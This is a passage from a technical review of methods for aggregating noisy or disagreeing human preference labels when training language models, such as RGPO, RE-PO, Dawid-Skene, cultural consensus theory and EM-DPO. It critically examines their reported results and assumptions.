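| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
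| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate in all 12 cases, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point. It lowered Qwen's Arena-Hard score twice on MultiPref and Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length control twice on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in 15 of the 36 comparisons across these three measures.

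Several of the largest gains from RGPO are on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, where SimPO alone made the models much worse. Llama's Arena-Hard score was 36.9% before training, 6.1% after SimPO and 26.1% after SimPO with RGPO. Qwen's length-controlled win rate was 49.1% before training, and training on HelpSteer2 lowered it with every method, with or without RGPO. In these cases, RGPO reduced the harm from training but still left the models worse than before training.

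### Better labels or fewer comparisons?

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of RGPO and tried alternatives. These results are for Llama trained on MultiPref with DPO:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights without Dawid-Skene | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
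| RGPO with $s$ itself as the weight | 35.5% | – |
| DPO without low-confidence labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid-Skene step. Using $s$ directly as the weight removes the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2. Evenly split comparisons then have a weight of 0, and a 3-to-1 vote has a weight of only 0.19.

But the Dawid-Skene step both changes which response some comparisons favour and labels many more comparisons as ties. Majority voting labelled 12% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 29% for Dawid-Skene. RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 comparisons, 19% fewer than the 9,177 used for ordinary DPO, which also explains why training took 19% less time. On HelpSteer2, Dawid-Skene raised the share of ties from 12% to 32%.

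Dropping ambiguous comparisons could help even if every annotator were equally reliable. Huang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by removing labels that annotators had marked as "not-confident" or "random-guess". This helped less than RGPO, but it removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (4%), whereas RGPO dropped an extra 1,753 whole comparisons (17% of the data set). A fairer control would drop the same number of comparisons as RGPO, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating anyone's reliability.

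Chance may also explain part of the gain. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed, and their results for different values of $\lambda$ suggest that scores vary considerably from run to run. Raising $\lambda$ from 2.5 to 3 lowers the weight of a unanimous comparison from 0.69 to 0.66 and leaves that of an evenly split one at 0.50, yet the length-controlled win rate rose from 36.4% to 39.1%. Such a small change in the weights is unlikely to have caused a 2.7-point rise, which is as large as RGPO's whole gain over DPO.

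Most annotators in MultiPref had estimated reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, but some had estimates below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few comparisons. Pseudo-counts or a hierarchical model would have made these estimates less extreme.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in a comparison's list of labels as a separate annotator. This gave six "annotators" with reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.70. If different people filled the same position on different comparisons, each score describes a mixture of people. Some of the differences between scores could also come from the comparisons, because the later positions are filled only when a comparison has extra labels. The gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore poor evidence that modelling individual annotators helps.

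### RE-PO

Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, or *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), estimates annotator reliability while the language model trains, in effect building Crowd-BT into the training. It can use data with one label per comparison because it checks each label against the language model's own prediction instead of against other annotators' labels.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the language model gives to the $i$-th label, calculated from the DPO score difference, and let $\eta_k$ be the reliability of the annotator who gave it. The E-step calculates the probability that the label is correct:

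$$w_i = \frac{p_i\, \eta_k}{p_i\, \eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The M-step sets each annotator's reliability to the average $w_i$ of their labels. It also trains the language model to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[ w_i \log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i) \big]$$

Suppose the model gives a label a 20% probability. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the label has a 69% probability of being correct. If the reliability is 0.6, that probability falls to 27%.

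In practice, Cao and colleagues update the reliabilities after every small batch of comparisons. The new value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the average $w_i$ in the batch, and every annotator starts at 0.9. DPO gives every label a probability of one half before training, so the early predictions follow the majority, as in Hosseini and colleagues' method. Annotators who disagree with those predictions lose influence later.

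RE-PO reverses labels only from annotators whose reliability is below one half, although Cao and colleagues describe a label with a very low $w_i$ as having its direction flipped. A label's pull on the score difference is $w_i - p_i$, which is positive whenever the annotator's reliability is above one half. With a reliability of 0.9, a label with a probability of 1% has a pull of 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO, so RE-PO almost ignores the label but does not reverse it.

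Some of the labels RE-PO discounts do look wrong. In one example, the response was supposed to be only the number of a topic category. The preferred response gave the right number but added a long series of unrelated questions and answers, while the other gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO gave the recorded preference a 4% chance of being correct.

### RE-PO's results

The main experiments used comparisons built from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts. They do not record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. They compared RE-PO with standard training and with label smoothing, which assumes that every label has the same small chance of being wrong. CPO is another DPO-like method, with an added term that makes the preferred response more probable. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

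| Method | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, smoothing | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, smoothing | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

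RE-PO beat standard training in all eight cases, but label smoothing beat RE-PO in two. With DPO, RE-PO also beat rDPO, which corrects for an overall rate of flipped labels and reached 28.1% for Mistral and 37.3% for Llama.

The largest gain, 7 points for Mistral with DPO, depends on the starting reliability and update speed. Other values gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%, a gain of 1.6 to 4.9 points. The main results use the settings that gave the best length-controlled win rate on this benchmark.

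MultiPref records who gave each label, so there Cao and colleagues could estimate a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. They also repeated the evaluation with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp:

| Method and judge | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, usual judge | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| RE-PO, usual judge | 31.8% | 41.1% |
| DPO, second judge | 30.2% | 36.3% |
| RE-PO, second judge | 32.9% | 40.4% |

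The gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points hardly change with the second judge. But with DPO they are no larger overall than the gains of 7.0 and 3.3 points on the UltraFeedback data, where RE-PO did not distinguish between annotators. Most of the benefit could therefore come from discounting individual labels to which the model assigns low probability, as R3M and RW-DPO do. Cao and colleagues did not test this by running RE-PO on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all annotators.

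### Does RE-PO recover reliability?

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's reliability updates converge to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the true preferences. Under these assumptions, the log-likelihood has only one maximum in $\eta$, as it does in Crowd-BT with fixed scores.

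The calibration assumption is demanding. Suppose that in every comparison the true preference favours the better response with 90% probability, and an annotator reports that preference correctly 80% of the time. The annotator then picks the better response in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. Models that all rank the responses correctly can still give different estimates of the annotator's reliability. A model that assigns the better response its true probability of 90% gives the correct estimate of 0.80, but one that assigns it 99% gives 0.74, and one that assigns it 75% gives 0.98.

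Cao and colleagues simulated annotators by taking GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers and adding random errors to copies of a data set. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on labels from one or two of these annotators. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones as the error rate rose. This is a favourable test, because each annotator labelled a whole data set and the errors were random. It did not include annotators who share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses, which the language model could learn and then treat as correct.

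MultiPref has no known correct answers against which to check its annotators. RE-PO estimated that most of them had a reliability close to 1, with a smaller group well below that. The estimates for the main group moved closer to 1 when Cao and colleagues raised the starting value, partly because the updates are gradual. When an annotator has appeared in only ten batches, the starting value still contributes 35% of their estimate.

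RGPO's average reliability for the same 227 people is 0.65, but this measures something different from RE-PO's figure. RGPO counts a vote for a tie as an error when one response is truly better, whereas in RE-PO someone who picks the lower-scored response in a close comparison may have reported a true preference.

### Using agreement without reliabilities

*ResponseRank* tested a simpler use of MultiPref's repeated labels. It trains a reward model on one randomly chosen label per comparison and uses all four labels to measure how strongly annotators agreed. The loss encourages larger score differences where agreement is stronger, and every annotator counts equally.

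Over 30 runs, this scored 3.0 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It also needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the Bradley-Terry model's final score. Agreement is therefore useful even without reliability estimates, so RGPO's gain over DPO does not by itself show that its reliability estimates help.

The same experiments show how much training length matters when labels are noisy. The Bradley-Terry model predicted the majority's preference in 74.2% of new MultiPref comparisons after two passes through the data, but in only 70.9% after three. During the third pass, the model probably learned some of the errors in individual labels. A method that discounts doubtful labels might gain partly by preventing this, but stopping earlier would address the problem with less computation. However, when only half the training data was used,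 stopping early lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 46.2% to 41.6%.

The choice of judge could also affect whether a training method appears to help. When Jha asked three open-weight language models to judge MultiPref comparisons, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. If a training method moves a language model towards the crowdworkers' tastes, a similar judge could count that as an improvement even where the experts would not. Neither Huang's team nor Cao's reports having people compare the trained models' responses.

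The two studies give each other some independent support. Both trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref with ordinary DPO and got similar length-controlled win rates, 35.6% and 36.7%. Both then improved on these results by treating some comparisons as less trustworthy than others. But the largest model in either study has only 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues updated it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They note that larger models may be more robust to noise, in which case the gains could shrink as models grow.

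## What if annotators disagree because their views differ?

Dawid-Skene and most of the models built on it assume that every item has one true label. For some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, there may be no such label. An annotator who consistently holds a minority view then appears to be making mistakes.

Suppose ten annotators label comments as offensive or not. They all share the same view of half the comments, but on the other half, three hold the opposite view to the other seven. Each annotator gives the answer they don't believe 5% of the time. Measured against the majority's view, the seven have an accuracy of 95%. The other three match that view on 95% of the uncontested comments but only 5% of the contested ones, so their accuracy is 50% and their weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The one-coin model therefore treats them as spammers and gives their labels no weight, even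 on the uncontested comments, where they are as accurate as the others.

Ignoring the three on the uncontested comments does little harm, because a majority of seven people who are each 95% accurate is almost always right. The contested comments are the bigger problem. On average, 68% of the votes on them go to the majority's view, which fairly reflects how divided the crowd is, but the one-coin model nearly always gives that view a probability above 99.9%. If 60% of the comments were contested, the three would have an accuracy of 41%, and the model would treat their labels as evidence for the opposite answer, even on the comments where everyone agrees.

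A full confusion matrix can keep some of the minority's information if they tend to disagree with the majority in the same direction. Suppose the majority finds all the contested comments offensive, and the uncontested half contains equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive comments. The three then answer "offensive" to 35% of the comments that the majority finds offensive and to 5% of the rest. An "offensive" label from any of them gets a weight of 1.95, and a "not offensive" label gets 0.38. The model now uses their labels, but it still counts their disagreement with the majority as error.

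### The case against a single true label

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call the ideal of one correct label a fallacy. They propose collecting many people's labels for each sentence and keeping the spread as a measure of the range of reasonable interpretations. They also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. One can make the objection without going nearly that far, because whether a comment is offensive can depend on the reader even if the date of an election does not.

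Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes the more moderate argument that some variation comes from real disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers, and that treating all of it as noise distorts a project's data, models and evaluations. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion after reviewing research published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025.

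Majority voting can also make the labels inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two sentences with similar content, only one of which the majority labels as hate speech. This can happen by chance when different people label different items. If each contested comment goes to three people from a large crowd split 70 to 30, the minority's view wins on about 22% of these comments. A classifier would then be trained on a mixture of two standards, although each annotator applied only one. Dawid-Skene would reduce the inconsistency by giving the minority less weight, but that would worsen another problem described in the paper, that aggregation leaves minority perspectives out of the data.

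### How much disagreement comes from differing views?

Agreement on subjective tasks is often low. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for a data set of emotions in text and 0.46 for one of hate speech. But carelessness lowers kappa too, so systematic differences between groups of annotators are better evidence that their views differ.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) found differences between groups of annotators in Wikipedia comments with about ten labels each. On comments labelled by both women and men, women marked 16.4% as toxic and men 12.1%. Native speakers of English marked 16.9% and other annotators 11.8%. Some non-native speakers may have missed insults, which would be an ordinary error. Missed insults of this kind don't explain the gap between women and men, which more probably reflects different standards.

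The best evidence on preference comparisons comes from the sample that Zhang and colleagues read. Differing tastes in length contributed to far more of the disagreements than errors in the responses did. This finding depends on their judgement of why the annotators disagreed.

Some disagreement comes from spammers, such as those who confessed in Phrase Detectives, rather than from differing views. People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, they found 683 such pairs of ratings, 20% of which differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

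Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real preference.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, depending on what they happen to notice.
- A measurement artefact comes from a faulty question or a misreading.
- A genuine preference is stable and reflects the person's values or tastes.

They classified 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% artefacts and 2% (one case) a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample contains only contradictory ratings, so it can't show how common genuine preferences are among all the ratings.

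Their proposed checks test whether a person's answers stay consistent over time, across different wordings and orders of presentation, and across items that involve the same value. Wording mattered in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests had nearly the same meaning, and 17% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs, so it could be quite different for other requests.

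The checks can themselves remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filter would mostly favour strict annotators over lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models.

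A person can also pass every check while answering a different question from everyone else. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be consistent. The remedy would be clearer instructions, since the two might agree once they knew which meaning was intended.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking people the same question repeatedly can measure how much of their disagreement lasts. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to do this for a single comparison. Code the two possible answers as +1 and −1, and let $m$ be the average answer one person would give if they could answer afresh many times. Across people, $m$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau$. The variance is zero if everyone has the same $m$, however careless they are, and large if people hold firm and opposite views.

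Two answers differ with probability $(1 - \text{average product})/2$. The average product is $\mu^2$ for two different people and $\mu^2 + \tau$ for the same person asked twice. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The table applies this to a contested comment from the opening example, with a large crowd in place of the ten annotators. The second column describes a crowd that shares one view but is very careless:

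| | Views split 70 to 30, 5% slips | One shared view, 32% slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels for the more common answer | 68% | 68% |
| Two different people disagree | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The same person gives two different answers | 9.5% | 43.5% |

These two crowds are indistinguishable if each person gives only one anonymous label, however many people are asked. Asking the same people again reveals the difference.

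A third possible cause is that people have no preference but must choose a response anyway. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions cannot detect this if people choose at random when forced. Letting people answer "neither" can detect it, so a project needs both repeated questions and this option to measure all three causes.

The formula assumes that, given a person's view, their second answer is independent of their first. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will appear to have a more settled view than they do. A habit of choosing the left response also counts as lasting disagreement unless the responses swap positions. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects meaningful differences in values.

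They tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels per comparison and up to 64 repeats. Real data sets such as MultiPref have far fewer. But a project can average over comparisons to estimate how much of its disagreement persists overall. If 500 people each repeated one comparison, the standard error of the rate at which they contradict themselves would be at most about 2 percentage points.

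### Testing for a shared answer key

An estimate of what most people think can be useful even if nobody calls it the truth. Karger and colleagues make this their target by defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. A company that trains one language model for everyone has to choose some standard, and it will usually want to remove careless labels first.

Anthropologists have a well-developed version of it called cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder published in 1986. It is a way to learn a community's beliefs from interviews when the researcher does not know the answers. The theory estimates a "culturally correct" answer to each question and defines a person's competence as how well they know those answers. For yes-or-no questions, the mathematics is the same as in the one-coin model. The agreement between two people, corrected for guessing,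 is the product of their competences, as in $C_{12} = a_1 a_2$ in the earlier section.

Unlike most uses of Dawid-Skene, the theory includes a test of whether a single answer key exists. If one exists, one factor should explain nearly all the agreement between people. The researcher puts the corrected agreement rates in a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each factor explains. As a common rule of thumb, researchers accept a single key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and everyone is positively related to the first factor. More recent work suggests requiring a larger ratio.

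The ten annotators from the opening example correctly fail this test. Two people with the same views have a corrected agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two people from opposite camps agree on most of the uncontested comments and disagree on most of the contested ones, so their corrected agreement averages to zero. If each diagonal entry is also 0.81, the agreement a person would have with a twin who makes independent errors, then the first two eigenvalues are 7 × 0.81 = 5.67 and 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. Their ratio is only 2.3, and the three dissenters are unrelated to the first factor.

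The test is less sensitive when the camps disagree about fewer items. If only 20% of the comments were contested, the eigenvalues would be 6.80 and 1.30, a ratio of 5.2, and the crowd would pass. The three would have an estimated accuracy of about 77%, although each of them follows their own view 95% of the time. A crowd can also fail the test without differing views, because people who copy one another or share a factual mistake can create a second factor too.

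### Modelling groups of annotators

A model can estimate several answer keys instead of one. Some newer versions of cultural consensus theory do this, and *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by how well they agree. In the opening example, such a model would give the three dissenters their own key and an accuracy of 95%. Once the keys are known, a few labels are enough to tell which group a new annotator probably belongs to. Each label on a contested comment changes the odds between the two groups by a factor of 19, so two labels that favour the same group turn even odds into 361 to 1.

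A model can include annotators' groups and still treat their differing views as bias. GroupAnno, a method by Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, gives each annotator a prior that depends on gender, age, education and first language, which helps it estimate the reliability of someone who has labelled few items. But it still assumes one true label per comment, and the evidence of group bias comes from comparing each annotator with the majority vote. If women mark more comments as toxic than the majority does, the model treats the difference as a bias to correct.

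For preference comparisons, a group needs its own reward function instead of its own list of answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train one language model for each hidden type of annotator. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, resembles Dawid-Skene with the roles changed, because it infers the hidden type of each annotator instead of the hidden label of each item. If $\eta_k$ is the share of annotators of type $k$, and $P_k$ is the probability that type $k$'s language model gives to a preference, the E-step calculates

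$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{annotator } i\text{'s preference } j)}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{annotator } i\text{'s preference } j)}$$

The value $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$. The M-step averages these probabilities to update the shares, then trains each type's language model with annotator $i$'s comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$.

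Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion surveys to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. EM-DPO predicted 73.5% of preferences correctly on average across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single model trained by ordinary DPO. The gain is tiny, even though the test used the best of EM-DPO's models for each country. However, EM-DPO produced larger score differences between the preferred and rejected answers.

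### When comparisons cannot reveal the groups

The same paper contains a result about when hidden types can be identified. Suppose half of all users like long responses and the other half like short ones equally strongly. If each user makes one comparison, the votes on every pair of responses will split 50 to 50. Spammers would produce the same data, and so would two opposite camps with weaker preferences, so even infinitely many users would not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

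Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for users who each compare only one pair of responses and follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, repeat the result without the single-comparison condition and credit it to different authors. The condition matters because someone who makes many varied comparisons reveals their own preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works if the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as the reward has features and there are enough answers to estimate the choice probabilities.

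Estimating each annotator's preferences separately is hard because each person gives few labels. The reward model for a language model with 7 billion parameters may use about 4,000 features, while annotators in MultiPref gave 184 labels each on average. Assuming that there are only a few types of annotator makes the problem easier, because labels from people of the same type can be combined into one estimate.

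Offering three responses instead of two also solves the problem in theory. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, with scores of 0, 3 and 6 for half the users and 6, 3 and 0 for the other half. Only about 5% of users would choose the medium response, compared with a third of spammers. Fox and colleagues proved the general case in 2012 for any distribution of preferences that isn't too spread out. Their proof requires features that vary freely around zero and are unrelated to who sees them.

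In practice the third option helped only a little. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. The table gives the share of preferences that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
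| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The last row also used more data, so not all of the remaining gap comes from the difficulty of finding the types.

### Training one model for people who disagree

A developer who wants a single model must still decide how to combine the groups. In their survey of learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues list several possible targets: an average over everyone, a particular group's preferences, each individual's preferences and a robust compromise. They think choosing among these is harder than fitting a richer model.

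Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with unlimited data, ordinary DPO implicitly ranks responses by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative from the data set. This can favour a response that nobody likes much. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium ones first by a very small margin. The ranking of two responses can also change when the data set contains more of a third, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

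Pooled preferences may not fit any ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. To match these majorities, the Bradley-Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Reliability weights could break the cycle by favouring some annotators, but the cycle is not evidence that anyone made a mistake.

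Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward across groups. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards give a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices the data leave open. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal that average, but even two labels from the same user allow an approximate correction to DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest loss any group suffers compared with having its own model, which protects small groups better.

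Averaging scores across groups still leaves the problem of estimating reliability. The Boltzmann model multiplies score differences by the annotator's reliability, so if each group has its own scores, the comparisons cannot separate reliability from the size of those differences. A group that answers carelessly gets small score differences, and so does a group that reads closely but has only mild preferences. Both then influence the average less than a group with strong, consistent preferences.
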